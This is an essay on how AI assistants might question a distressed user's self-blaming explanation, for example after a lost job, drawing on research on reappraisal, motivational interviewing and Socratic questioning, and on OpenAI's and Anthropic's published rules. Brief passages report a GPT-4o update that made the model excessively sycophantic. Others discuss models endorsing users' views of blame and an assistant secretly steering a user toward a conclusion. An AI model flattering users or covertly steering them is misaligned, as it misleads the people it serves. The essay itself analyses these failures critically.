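In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) tested how people react to different replies. They analysed results from 115 people, mostly students, who spent 15 minutes writing about a stressful event. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and half about the event's consequences, its challenges and their positive thoughts about it. Some then received a message that appeared to come from another participant, though a computer sent the same text to everyone in the same group.

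The sympathetic message said that the writer's experience must have been intense and that the sender had been through something similar, and it included the words "I understand how it must have felt". In the reappraisal message, the sender admired how the writer had dealt with the situation, said, "Learning from these experiences is very important," and added that the writer would know better how to deal with a similar situation next time. A third group received no reply. The table gives average scores, from 1 to 5, for people who had written about their emotions.

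| Reply | Negative emotions | Symptoms such as headache |
|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Sympathy | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| None | 2.19 | 1.69 |

Among people who had just expressed their feelings, sympathy had no detectable benefit, while reappraisal reduced negative emotions compared with either alternative. Neither message made a difference to people who had already begun to make sense of the event, perhaps because they had already done for themselves what the reappraisal message was meant to do. Batenburg and Das had expected the first group to need comfort and the second to benefit from reappraisal.

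This is encouraging for reinterpretation, but the evidence is thin. Only 54 people wrote about their emotions, about 18 for each type of reply. When the researchers adjusted for how serious each person's event was, the evidence that the replies worked differently in the two writing groups became weaker (p = 0.059). Each type of support was a single message, so the praise in one of them could explain the result. The sender claimed to have read the person's story, but the messages would have fitted almost any story, and neither questioned anyone's account of why the event had happened.

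Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023), in *How to Improve Others' Emotions*, paired 242 students who didn't know each other and recorded their conversations. After a short warm-up, one student in each pair spent six minutes on a video call telling the other about something stressful. The listener then rated how much they had tried to change the speaker's view of the situation and how far they had accepted the speaker's emotions. The speaker rated how they had felt.

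Some listeners responded as an assistant might to the user who lost their job. One told a jobseeker, "The market now is just bad. Don't feel too bad about yourself." Another was more accepting and called the job search demoralizing.

Speakers felt better when their listeners reported using more reappraisal. Each extra point on the listener's seven-point scale went with 0.22 points more positive emotion and 0.12 points less negative emotion, both on five-point scales. Acceptance had no significant direct link with how speakers felt. However, speakers found listeners who used more of either approach more responsive (caring, understanding and validating), and speakers with responsive listeners felt better. The researchers concluded that reappraisal worked partly because it showed the speaker that someone was trying to help.

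Listeners also didn't have to choose between offering reappraisal and being accepting, since those who offered more reappraisal were about as accepting as the rest (the correlation was −0.05). But Jurkiewicz and colleagues looked for signs that reappraisal needs a responsive listener to succeed and found none.

The study was planned as an experiment, but its instructions to listeners failed to change what they did, so it could only report correlations. A listener might be more willing to try cheering up a speaker who is easy to cheer up. The speakers also weren't very distressed, with negative emotion averaging 1.46 on a scale that starts at 1. A user in despair may react differently to being told about the job market.

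The kind of distress may also matter. In *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021) had people write about something that was troubling them and then receive written help from strangers. They theorized that anxiety responds to a threat, which a person may still be able to avoid, while sadness responds to a loss that has already happened. Advice on changing the situation should therefore help more with anxiety, and reappraisal more with sadness. The recipients' ratings fitted this theory after the researchers adjusted for differences in their emotional and social well-being. A user who is sad about losing their job might also be anxious about the rent, and reinterpreting the dismissal won't help them pay it.

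### People who don't want cheering up

Denise Marigold and her colleagues found that encouragement often fails with people who have low self-esteem. According to the New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need*, they compared "positive reframing", such as "at least you learned something", with "negative validation", such as "that really sucks". People with low self-esteem were more receptive to the validation, and reframing didn't necessarily make them feel better.

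According to Medical Xpress' *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* (2014), people with low self-esteem want those close to them to see them as they see themselves. They also tend to read an unsuccessful job application as evidence that they are worthless in general. So they are among the people most likely to bring an assistant a harsh explanation of a setback, and they may be less willing than anyone else to accept a kinder one.

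Marigold's research concerns which kind of support participants will accept. It doesn't show that their harsh explanations are right, or that they are better off keeping them. An assistant that agrees with "I'm useless" because the user seems to want agreement has gone beyond validating the user's feelings and endorsed the explanation.

### Why the results differ

In Batenburg and Das's experiment, a reappraisal message similar to "At least you learned something" reduced distress, but Marigold uses that phrase as an example of what not to say to people with low self-esteem. The results probably differ partly because the recipients did. Batenburg and Das didn't select people by self-esteem, so a minority could have reacted badly even though distress fell on average. Their participants disagreed about how appropriate, pleasant and supportive the message was, rating it 3.17 out of 5 on average,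 with a standard deviation of 1.11.

The wording differed too. "At least" suggests that the event wasn't so bad, which disputes the person's feeling as well as their interpretation. Batenburg and Das's message began by thanking and praising the writer, and it didn't minimise anything. Jurkiewicz and colleagues gave "I'm sure you did okay" as an example of *suppression*, in which a listener discourages someone from expressing their emotions. The more listeners did this, the less responsive speakers found them. The remark about the bad job market is also reassuring, but it gives the jobseeker a reason they can check.

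Timing is harder to assess. Many people believe that a helper should listen first and reinterpret later. Batenburg and Das's result partly fits that advice, because the reappraisal helped people who had just spent 15 minutes expressing their feelings. But nobody in the experiment received a reappraisal before telling their story, and nobody received sympathy and reappraisal together. Nearly half the participants were writing about events that had happened about two or more years earlier, and someone who had lost their job that morning might have reacted badly to the same message.

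The studies also measured different outcomes. Marigold's work is largely about whether people welcome support, and Shu and colleagues asked recipients how helpful it was. Batenburg and Das measured distress separately and found that it was almost unrelated to how people rated the message. Participants rated both messages about equally and felt slightly closer to the sympathetic sender, but only the other message reduced their distress. Jurkiewicz and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.64) between how responsive the listener seemed and the speaker's positive emotions. Some of that correlation comes from the questionnaire, which counted feeling "grateful" and "touched" as positive emotions. Responsiveness had a much weaker correlation with negative emotions (−0.22).

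So a person can feel supported without feeling less distressed. A company that trains an assistant on users' ratings of its replies could end up with one that people like but that does little for their distress. The ratings are still useful, because a user who feels insulted by a reinterpretation, even a good one, may leave the conversation before it can help.

### Two versions of the lost job

Suppose the user who lost their job was one of the recent hires the firm laid off after losing its biggest client, and nothing they did could have saved the job. If they have told the assistant about the layoffs, it can point out that the firm seems to have chosen people by when they joined, not by how well they worked. The user can check this and has little to lose by believing it. Their sadness about the job isn't protecting them from anything, and they may be more willing to apply for similar jobs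 if they stop thinking they are unsuited to the work.

Suppose instead that the user had years of poor reviews. The remark about the layoffs would be false. "At least you learned something" could be true, but it might take away a discomfort pushing them towards different work. This is close to Troy's example of trouble at work. The assistant could accept that the job was a bad fit and question only what the user concludes from it, because failing at one kind of work doesn't make a person useless at every other kind. Then it could turn to what they can change, for example by asking which parts of the job went badly and whether training would have helped. In Gross's terms, that would be moving from cognitive change to situation modification.

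The two users differ less in controllability than this suggests, since neither can undo the dismissal and both can decide what to apply for next. An assistant would do better to ask which part of the problem the user can still affect than to classify the whole situation as controllable or not.

The assistant also can't simply take the user's word for how much control they have. Haines and colleagues measured how much control people thought they had, and *The mediating role of controllability appraisals and coping strategies* suggests that such beliefs may influence how people cope with losing a job. But a user who says "I'm not cut out for this kind of work" has already assumed that the cause is outside their control. If the assistant accepts that and helps them make peace with it, it may be comforting someone who only needed a better manager or a six-week course.

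## How can an explanation be questioned without provoking resistance?

Even when an assistant has good reasons to question a user's explanation, doing it clumsily can make the user defend it harder. Addiction counsellors know this problem well, because many of their clients don't think they drink too much. One trial in their field compared arguing with clients to listening to them.

### Breaking people down

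For decades, many American addiction programmes tried to break through clients' denial by force. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces much of this approach to Synanon, a community of former addicts founded in California in 1958, whose members attacked and ridiculed each other in group sessions. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 programmes had modelled themselves on it. In one case from 1983, colleagues surrounded an executive and threatened to fire him if he didn't get help for his drinking. When he tried to deny he had a problem, a medical director told him to shut up, because "alcoholics are liars".

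Under this approach, the client's own account could not change the conclusion, because admitting to a drinking problem confirmed it and denying it was treated as a symptom. An assistant would reason the same way if it attributed every objection from a depressed user to the depression.

White and Miller reported that four decades of research had not produced one clinical trial in which confrontational counselling worked, and that several studies had documented harm. Miller isn't a neutral judge, because he invented the main rival method, but a critic could refute the claim about trials by naming one that succeeded.

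### How motivational interviewing works

That rival method is motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change and avoids arguing. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, say it grew out of an unexpected result. In an earlier trial of behaviour therapy for problem drinkers, supervisors ranked nine counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The ranking predicted about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking after six months and a quarter after two years. Nine counsellors are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect was much larger than any difference between the treatments.

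The method starts from *ambivalence*, since most people who drink too much have reasons both to stop and to carry on. A client's statements in favour of stopping are called *change talk*, and those in favour of carrying on are called *sustain talk*. If a counsellor argues for stopping, the client is left to argue for carrying on. Miller and Rose connect this to two older theories. According to one, people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have said, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. According to the other, people partly learn what they believe by listening to themselves. On either theory, a client who spends an hour defending their drinking may leave more attached to it.

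So the counsellor tries to get the client to make the case for change. *Evidence for motivational interviewing in educational settings among medical schools* divides the work into four tasks: building a relationship, agreeing on a goal, drawing out the client's reasons and making a plan. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* (Hogan, Catley and colleagues, 2020) lists the techniques that count as consistent with the method, three of which matter most here.

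An *open question* is one that the client can't answer with yes or no, such as "What worries you about your drinking, if anything?" Suppose the client replies, "Nothing much, though my daughter won't get in the car with me any more." The counsellor might then offer a *reflection*, a statement that gives the client's meaning back to them. A simple reflection stays close to the client's words ("Your daughter won't get in the car with you"), while a complex one adds something the client only implied ("You don't like her being afraid of you"). The counsellor responds to the remark about the daughter rather than to "nothing much" because the remark about the daughter favours change.

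The counsellor also asks permission before giving information or advice. For example, they might ask, "Would you like to know how your drinking compares with other people's?" A client who says yes has less reason to resist the information. Confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice are all inconsistent with the method.

*Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* reports that reviews have found small to moderate effects of motivational interviewing on substance use, and that these effects vary a lot. Miller and Rose themselves list trials in which it had no effect on smoking, drug use or eating disorders.

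### Forty-two problem drinkers

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, tested the central claim directly by offering 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up in which a counsellor gave them feedback about their drinking. They randomly assigned each person to a confrontational check-up, a client-centred check-up or a waiting list. The same counsellors delivered both styles. In the confrontational style, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any resistance, while in the client-centred style they listened and asked about the clients' own concerns.

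Clients argued more when counsellors confronted them. Miller and Rose report that clients in the client-centred group made about twice as many statements in favour of changing ("change talk") and showed half as much resistance as those in the confrontational group. Because clients were randomly assigned to a style and the same counsellors used both, the style probably caused the difference.

But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later. With about 14 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. It is also possible that being argued with is unpleasant but does little lasting damage, or that the feedback mattered more than how it was delivered.

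The evidence that confrontation does harm is a strong correlation within the trial. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). But clients who were determined to keep drinking may have provoked more confrontation.

Some people also react worse to pressure than others. In *Less directiveness by therapists improves drinking outcomes of reactant clients* (Karno and Longabaugh, 2005), raters watched videotaped therapy sessions with 141 clients and scored each client's *reactance*, or tendency to resist being influenced. Clients with medium or high reactance drank more over the following year if their therapist had been directive. The therapist's directiveness made no difference for clients with low reactance.

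Besides confrontation, two other kinds of directiveness predicted worse drinking: interpreting what the client said and introducing new topics. An assistant is interpreting when it suggests another cause for a job loss, and introducing a topic when it asks whether the firm dismissed anyone else. So a user who bristles easily might object even to gentle questioning. The assistant has no reactance score for the user, but it can stop pushing when the user writes "you don't know that".

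### Which parts of the theory held up

The theory of motivational interviewing predicts that good technique will produce more change talk and less sustain talk, and that this will lead to better behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested each step using 36 studies, most of them about alcohol or drugs, with 3,025 participants in total. In the table, "recommended" techniques fit the method, such as open questions and reflections, and "discouraged" techniques don't, such as warnings.

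| Predicted link | Correlation | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended techniques go with more change talk | 0.55 | Yes |
| Recommended techniques go with less sustain talk | 0.40 | No, they went with more |
| Discouraged techniques go with less change talk | Not significant | No |
| Discouraged techniques go with more sustain talk | 0.16 | Yes |
| A higher share of recommended techniques goes with a higher share of change talk | 0.11 | Yes |
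| A higher share of complex reflections goes with a higher share of change talk | 0.05 | Yes |
| More reflections per question go with a higher share of change talk | Not significant | No |
| Change talk goes with less risky behaviour later | Not significant | No |
| Sustain talk goes with more risky behaviour later | 0.19 | Yes |
| A higher share of change talk goes with less risky behaviour later | −0.16 | Yes |
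| Therapist empathy goes with less risky behaviour later | Not significant | No |

Magill and colleagues say that seven of the ten links had support, leaving aside empathy, which belongs to a separate part of the theory. Only six of the seven ran in the predicted direction. The other seems to be the link between recommended techniques and sustain talk, which was significant but ran in the opposite direction.

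The large figures at the top are partly due to session length, since longer sessions contain more of everything. The correlation drops to 0.11 when shares are used instead of counts, which avoids this problem. Empathy may not have predicted anything because almost all the therapists were highly empathetic. They were trained, worked in closely monitored trials, and had an average empathy score of 4.3 out of 5.

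Sustain talk predicted worse results, while change talk on its own predicted nothing. The first finding is some reason not to provoke a person into defending their position, although people who don't intend to change would naturally say so anyway. The second is a reason not to read too much into a user saying "I suppose you're right." Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, found that some kinds of change talk and sustain talk predict behaviour better than others. Miller and Rose doubt that the words themselves cause change, pointing out that chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to help. They think change talk may only be a sign that someone is privately making up their mind.

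The evidence is even weaker outside addiction. Hogan and colleagues coded sessions with 62 adults who were taking medication for HIV. Therapists who used more of the recommended techniques heard a lower share of change talk, possibly because they worked harder with reluctant patients. Nothing that either person said predicted whether patients became better at taking their pills on time, which depends on more than motivation.

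### Going at the person's pace

Miller and Rose describe a trial in which adding a session of motivational interviewing to drug treatment made no difference overall. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein therefore went through the recordings to see how strongly clients committed themselves to giving up drugs at each point in the session. Commitment rose steadily among clients who later did well. Among those who did badly, it dropped while the therapist was presenting feedback on their drug use and again at the end, when the therapist asked them to agree to a plan.

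Miller had written the manual, which required therapists to complete every step in one session. He and Rose concluded that therapists had pressed on with clients who weren't ready. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it is only a plausible guess. But assistants are prone to the same mistake, because they can offer sympathy, a new explanation and a five-step plan in one long reply, before the user can react to any of it.

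### A case for being blunt

Polcin (2006) thinks in *Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing* that the reaction against confrontation went too far. Many counsellors concentrated on being client-centred and neglected the directive half of motivational interviewing. Polcin redefines confrontation as telling clients about the harm their substance use may cause them, and argues that the method needs it.

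White and Miller condemn harsh confrontation, with its ridicule and humiliation, and the techniques that Hogan and colleagues list include raising a concern with the client's permission. The remaining disagreement with White and Miller is only about how readily a counsellor should bring up bad news.

Polcin's version could be useful to an assistant. Suppose the user who lost their job adds, "So I've decided to cancel Thursday's interview." The assistant could say, "If you cancel, you may lose your chance at that job before you know why the last one ended." The user may not like such a direct reply, but it is about what they could lose by cancelling, and they can accept it without giving up their view of themselves.

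### Socratic questioning

Cognitive therapists have a problem closer to the assistant's, because they question people's beliefs rather than their drinking. Their main tool is Socratic questioning, which trauma therapists use to get clients to examine their self-blame. Many therapists used to teach it as a way of changing clients' minds. The psychologist Christine Padesky objected in 1993 that its purpose should be discovery, and that good questions were only part of the process.

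Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, describes four stages, using a client who says, "I looked so weird at the party."

1. The therapist asks for information, such as who was there and how the client knows they looked weird.
2. The therapist listens with empathy, including for what is missing. This client hasn't mentioned anyone else noticing.
3. The therapist summarises what has come up, preferably in writing and in the client's own words.
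4. The therapist asks the client what they make of it all and how it fits with what they believed at the start.

Padesky wants therapists to repeat a client's own words, like a "humble parrot". If a client has had a "tough week" and the therapist calls it "challenging", the client has to stop and decide whether that word fits, and may wonder if the therapist thinks they can't cope. Motivational interviewers, by contrast, value complex reflections, which go beyond what the client said. The evidence hardly favours either approach. Magill and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 for complex reflections, and Padesky argues from clinical experience. An assistant that repeated every message word for word would be maddening, but it can keep the words that matter. If a user says they are "not cut out for this kind of work", replying "you feel inadequate" turns a claim about one kind of work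 into a broader one.

Padesky also describes Stuart, a depressed client who called himself a complete failure. One therapist tried to change his mind by reminding him of his successes. Another asked what he wanted, and learned that he wanted to talk to his children more, laugh more and encourage them. Stuart agreed to try this during the week, and the therapist didn't first have to persuade him that he wasn't a failure.

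For a long time, almost no one studied whether any of this works. The 2015 review *The Socratic Method in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* found no direct evidence that it did. That same year, Braun, Strunk and colleagues reported that Socratic questioning predicted greater improvement from one session to the next in depressed patients early in treatment. Padesky notes that this held even after the researchers accounted for how patients rated their relationship with the therapist, so the result wasn't simply due to patients improving more with therapists they liked.

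Later work from the same group examined who benefits and why. Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021) studied 55 adults with major depression to see which patients gained most. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery*, a 2023 review, reports that the benefit is clearest for patients with a pessimistic bias, perhaps because they have the most to discover. Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, in *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction*, report evidence that the questioning works by changing how patients think.

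None of this research randomly assigned patients to more or less questioning, and therapists may find it easier to ask good questions of patients who are already improving. The 2023 review also found no research on whether patients whose therapists question them more are better off when therapy ends. In an experiment Padesky describes, viewers watched a ten-minute video of a therapist who either explained things to a client with panic disorder or drew them out with questions. Viewers preferred the questions and thought the therapist who asked them was more empathic, but they were watching someone else's therapy.

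### Do these methods suit an assistant?

Counsellors developed both methods for clients who had agreed to talk about a particular problem. However, three quarters of the samples that Magill and colleagues analysed consisted of people who weren't seeking treatment, and some studies included students whose college had ordered them to attend. Those people still knew that the conversation was about their drinking or drug use, whereas someone who tells an assistant about a lost job may only want to be heard.

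A bigger difficulty is that motivational interviewing requires knowing which change to encourage. A counsellor can usually be confident that a heavy drinker would be better off drinking less. The assistant doesn't know whether the job-loss user would be better off with a different explanation, because it doesn't know which explanation is true. If it treated "maybe it wasn't my fault" as change talk and encouraged more of it, it would push the user with three years of poor reviews towards a falsehood. *Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors* notes that the method doesn't confront mistaken beliefs in the first place.

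It also assumes that the person is ambivalent. *Supporting and Non-Stigmatizing Communication in the Process of Weight Change* describes it as particularly useful for people who are reluctant or uncertain about changing. Some users will be unsure why they lost a job, and an open question may bring out their doubts, but users who are sure have no doubts to bring out.

The word "resistance" can mislead because it suggests that the helper is right and the client is refusing to accept it. A user who rejects an assistant's suggestion may be defending a belief because it is theirs, or may know the suggestion is wrong because they were there. The assistant should treat an objection as evidence about what happened and ask what it is based on.

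Socratic questioning fits better because it deals with beliefs and, in Padesky's version, leaves the answer open. But a study she cites found it among the hardest skills for cognitive therapists to learn. She also relies on things a text-based assistant can't use, such as a warm smile and silence while a client thinks. An assistant reading a typed "ok" also can't see a slight shrug that weakens a promise, as Amrhein's coders could.

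### Two conversations about the lost job

Both of these invented conversations begin with the job-loss user's original message. In the first, the assistant tries to correct them.

| The assistant writes | The user answers | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. Please don't blame yourself, though. Companies cut jobs all the time, and it probably had nothing to do with you." | "You don't know that. I missed two deadlines in January." | The assistant contradicts a claim it can't check. The user defends it with evidence against themselves. |
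| "Everyone misses deadlines! It doesn't mean you're not capable." | "Nobody else on my team did, and my manager noticed." | The assistant brushes aside the user's evidence, so the user brings more. They are now making the case for their own incompetence. |
| "But they hired you, so they must have seen something in you." | "And then they found out they were wrong. Anyway, thanks." | The argument is weak and the user beats it easily. "Thanks" ends the conversation, and the assistant still doesn't know what happened in March. |

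Every reply in the first conversation is kind, and much gentler than the confrontation used in 1970s alcohol counselling. But by arguing for one side, the assistant leaves the user to defend the other. In the second conversation, the assistant asks questions instead.

| The assistant writes | The user answers | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| "Losing a job is a real blow, and it makes sense that you've been low. What happened in the weeks before?" | "I missed two deadlines in January. Then in March they called me in and said my position was going." | The assistant validates the feeling and leaves the cause alone. The open question allows an answer that supports the user's explanation or one that doesn't. |
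| "So you missed two deadlines, and in March they said your position was going. Did anyone else lose their job around then?" | "Four of us. Everyone who'd joined in the last two years." | The summary uses the user's words and keeps the deadlines in. The question is about a fact that the user's explanation gave them no reason to mention. |
| "That makes me think of one way firms choose who goes. Would it help if I told you?" | "Go on." | The assistant asks permission. If the user says no, it can drop the subject. |
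| "Some firms let the newest people go first, however good they are. Yours may have done that, though I can't rule out the deadlines. How does that fit with what you thought?" | "Maybe. One of the four was really good. I still think I was slow, though." | The assistant offers another cause, says how sure it is and asks the user to compare the two. The user finds a new piece of evidence and keeps part of their own account. |

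The assistant doesn't need to dispute that the user was slow. They may well have been, and being slow is a much smaller problem than being unsuited to the work. The assistant could ask which tasks took them longest.

If the user had said, "No, only me, and I'd had bad reviews for three years," the assistant would have had no reason to bring up how firms choose. The first assistant had already reassured the user, so it would have had to back down or keep reassuring someone who knew better.

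These conversations illustrate the theory but don't test it. A real user might find the first assistant comforting, or get tired of the second one's questions and want to know what it thinks. Asking permission also adds a message to the conversation. An assistant could avoid this by writing, "Tell me if this is no use, but some firms let the newest people go first."

### When asking becomes steering

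Some questions are really corrections, such as "Don't you think they were probably just cutting costs?" The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a common mistake called *provided discovery*, in which the therapist tries to tell the client what to discover. In *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive behavior therapy*, Kazantzis, Fairburn and colleagues asked a panel of experts whether Socratic questioning is meant to inform clients, correct them or dispute what they think.

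Motivational interviewers steer clients on purpose. When a client has mixed feelings about drinking, for example, the interviewer chooses which half of the client's sentence to repeat, hoping to hear more of it. Interviewers defend this by saying that the client supplies the reasons and remains free to keep drinking. That defence is fair when the client knows the interviewer wants them to drink less, because the client can then object to being steered.

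An assistant with a hidden goal has no such defence. Suppose it has decided to reduce the user's self-blame. The user mentions two missed deadlines, a complaint from a client and a round of layoffs, and the assistant replies, "So there were layoffs. What was that like?" It continues this way for ten messages without saying anything false, until the user concludes that they lost the job because of the layoffs. They will probably trust that conclusion more than if the assistant had told them, because it seems to be their own. This is why the method works, and why using it secretly is manipulative.

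Any question draws attention to one thing rather than another, so it would be too strict to object to all steering. It matters more that the assistant would take either answer seriously and be willing to tell the user why it asked. It can often give the reason along with the question, as in "I'm asking because firms sometimes cut jobs for reasons unrelated to anyone's work, and I don't know if yours did." This openness may make the question less effective, if Wilson and Linville's videos worked partly because their purpose was disguised. Whether a user must agree before an assistant tries to change their mind is a moral question that trials can't settle.

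Sometimes the assistant already has a well-founded view and should state it rather than disguise it as a question. If a woman writes, "He hits me because I wind him up," it would be coy to reply, "What makes you feel that it's your fault?" and wait for her to work it out. The assistant can tell her that he is responsible for hitting her, and use its questions to find out whether she is safe.

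## What are assistants told to do, and what do they do?

Therapists learn through training and supervision how to question a client, while assistants learn partly from documents that their makers publish. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. Both contain rules about flattery, honesty, autonomy and wellbeing that affect whether an assistant should question a user's explanation.

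### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default in the first version of the spec, from May 2024. An assistant that took this literally could not have suggested another reason for the job loss. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) describes an assistant that is "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user or challenge their thinking". The assistant may sympathise with a user's reasons for a view, but it should not adopt the view just to agree with them.

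OpenAI also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks if she will ever forgive them, and OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." The reply "I'm sure it wasn't your fault" has the same problem if the assistant knows nothing about the job. In mental health conversations, OpenAI tells assistants to avoid diagnoses and unrealistic reassurance, and to help users feel heard and explore their experience instead of trying to fix the problem.

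OpenAI's rule against steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" is the one that most discourages questioning a user's explanation. OpenAI counts selective emphasis as steering, so an assistant that kept returning to the layoffs to reduce a user's self-blame would break the rule.

OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample replies, some of which deal with a user's explanation of their own distress.

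| What the user believes | Reply OpenAI approves | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Their friends never understand them, so they might as well stop talking to them | Suggests that friends who don't understand straight away may still care | Agrees that people let you down, and offers itself instead |
| Newscasters can read their thoughts (the user seems calm) | Asks about times when the news didn't match their thoughts | Agrees that it does seem that way |
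| Newscasters can read their thoughts (the user is stressed) | Says this can be a symptom of stress and suggests seeing a clinician | Confirms it and invents hidden microphones |
| They have let everyone down again, and they might kill themselves | Says that feeling this way is painful, and gives crisis numbers | Tells them there is a lot to live for |

The approved replies about friends and newscasters go against what the user believes. The question to the calm user is brief Socratic questioning, because it asks for evidence that someone with that belief would have no reason to notice. But OpenAI marks the same reply down when the user is stressed, because it ignores the stress. The approved reply to the suicidal user validates the feeling and doesn't question the belief. This seems right, since a person in danger needs help more urgently than a discussion of whether they let everyone down.

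The newscaster belief is almost certainly false, so it is a poor guide to responding to "I'm not cut out for this kind of work." The example about friends is closer to that case, because an assistant can't know whether those friends care. The approved reply says only that a lack of understanding "doesn't always mean they don't care".

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further update in August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The job-loss user's premise is unsupported by their first message, but not necessarily false.

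### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to Claude's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". The document treats avoiding sycophancy as part of caring about users. It describes flattery, manipulation and "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful.

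These principles could support opposite replies to the job-loss message, since agreeing might enable an unhealthy pattern and disagreeing might be paternalistic. Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be good for another person. But experienced people disagree about that too, as the dispute over confronting drinkers showed.

Anthropic's rule on autonomy protects a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". That clearly includes deciding whether to apply for similar jobs. The firm's reason for dismissing the user is a question of fact, so Claude could question the user's explanation without overriding their choices. In practice the explanation and the decision are hard to separate, because a user who changes their mind about why they were dismissed may also change their mind about what to apply for.

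Anthropic also warns Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A message like the job-loss user's is often ambiguous because it doesn't contain a request. The user may want sympathy, an opinion or help finding work.

Both companies therefore tell their assistants not to agree just to please the user, and OpenAI explicitly forbids comforting lies and covert steering. An assistant can still only validate the feeling, ask what happened, or suggest another cause for the suffering. Neither company's general principles settle which is best for this user.

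Neither company promises that its models follow the rules. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it. Models' behavior can differ greatly from the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy.

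### A template for sympathy

Researchers have found that assistants' replies to people in distress are surprisingly alike. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the language of such replies into ten tactics, including paraphrasing, validating, advising and asking questions. In its first study, three models and a group of people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support.

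Each model paraphrased the post in at least 97% of its replies and validated the writer's feelings in at least 90%. But questions appeared in only 11% of replies from Llama 3.1, 6% from GPT-4 Turbo and 1% from Qwen2.5.

The models' replies also followed a predictable order. A typical reply opened with sympathy, alternated between paraphrase and validation, sometimes added encouragement, and then gave advice and information. A longer template built from these parts matched 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% in a separate sample. Human replies were more varied.

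A reply of this kind to the job-loss user might read:

> I'm so sorry. Losing a job because the work wasn't the right fit is painful, and it's understandable that you've been low. You'll get through this. It could help to list your strengths and look into careers that use them.

In this invented example, the assistant assumes the user's theory is correct in both its paraphrase and its advice. Asking what happened in March might have prevented this.

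Raters gave the models' replies an average of about 4.2 for empathy, compared with 3.7 for replies written by people. However, the models in this research are now old, and Gueorguieva and colleagues limited their replies to about 150 words, which may have discouraged questions. Each model also wrote only one reply, so we can't tell from the figures whether it would have asked something later.

### How a newer model responds

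Chi and colleagues, who found that comfort and agreement vary independently, studied the more recent GPT-5.6 using 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, two for venting and two for advice. They excluded posts containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so the model had to work out from the content whether the poster was venting or asking for advice.

Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer every post three times. They gave it no special instructions the first time, then told it once that it was the writer's close friend and once that it was the writer's licensed therapist. The two judge models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, recorded whether each reply contained each of the nine behaviours and, if so, how strongly.

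| Group of behaviours | Examples | Share of replies containing each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the user | 80–93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, contradicting the user's view of who is to blame | 68–85% |
| Endorse | Agreeing about other people's motives or who is to blame | 19–40% |

Chi and colleagues worry mainly about endorsement, but GPT-5.6 reframed far more often than it endorsed. Contradicting the user about blame is one of the three reframing behaviours, so by this count at least two thirds of replies rejected something the user had said or implied about fault. Because GPT-5.6 had no information beyond the post, it could easily have told some people they had done nothing wrong when they had.

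The true share may be lower because of a flaw in the scoring guide. A judge first decides whether a behaviour is present and then rates its strength from 1 to 4. But for contradiction, 1 means "No discordance", so a judge could record a contradiction as present and then rate it as absent. Several other scales have the same flaw. Chi and colleagues also had no way to check whether the users' accounts were true, so we can't tell from their figures how often the model agreed with true accounts or disagreed with false ones.

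### Friends agree more than therapists

The one-line instructions changed the kind of support the model gave. The table shows how much each instruction changed the scores, in standard deviations, compared with replies written without instructions.

| | Told it was a friend | Told it was a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

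Both instructions made the replies more comforting, but the "friend" agreed more and the "therapist" questioned more. The share of replies that endorsed the user's interpretation of what other people meant was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist, and the share that agreed with the user's judgement of who was at fault was 7 points higher. The friend's replies were no more likely to heighten the emotion, so a user who watches for outrage as a sign that the assistant is encouraging them would miss most of this extra agreement.

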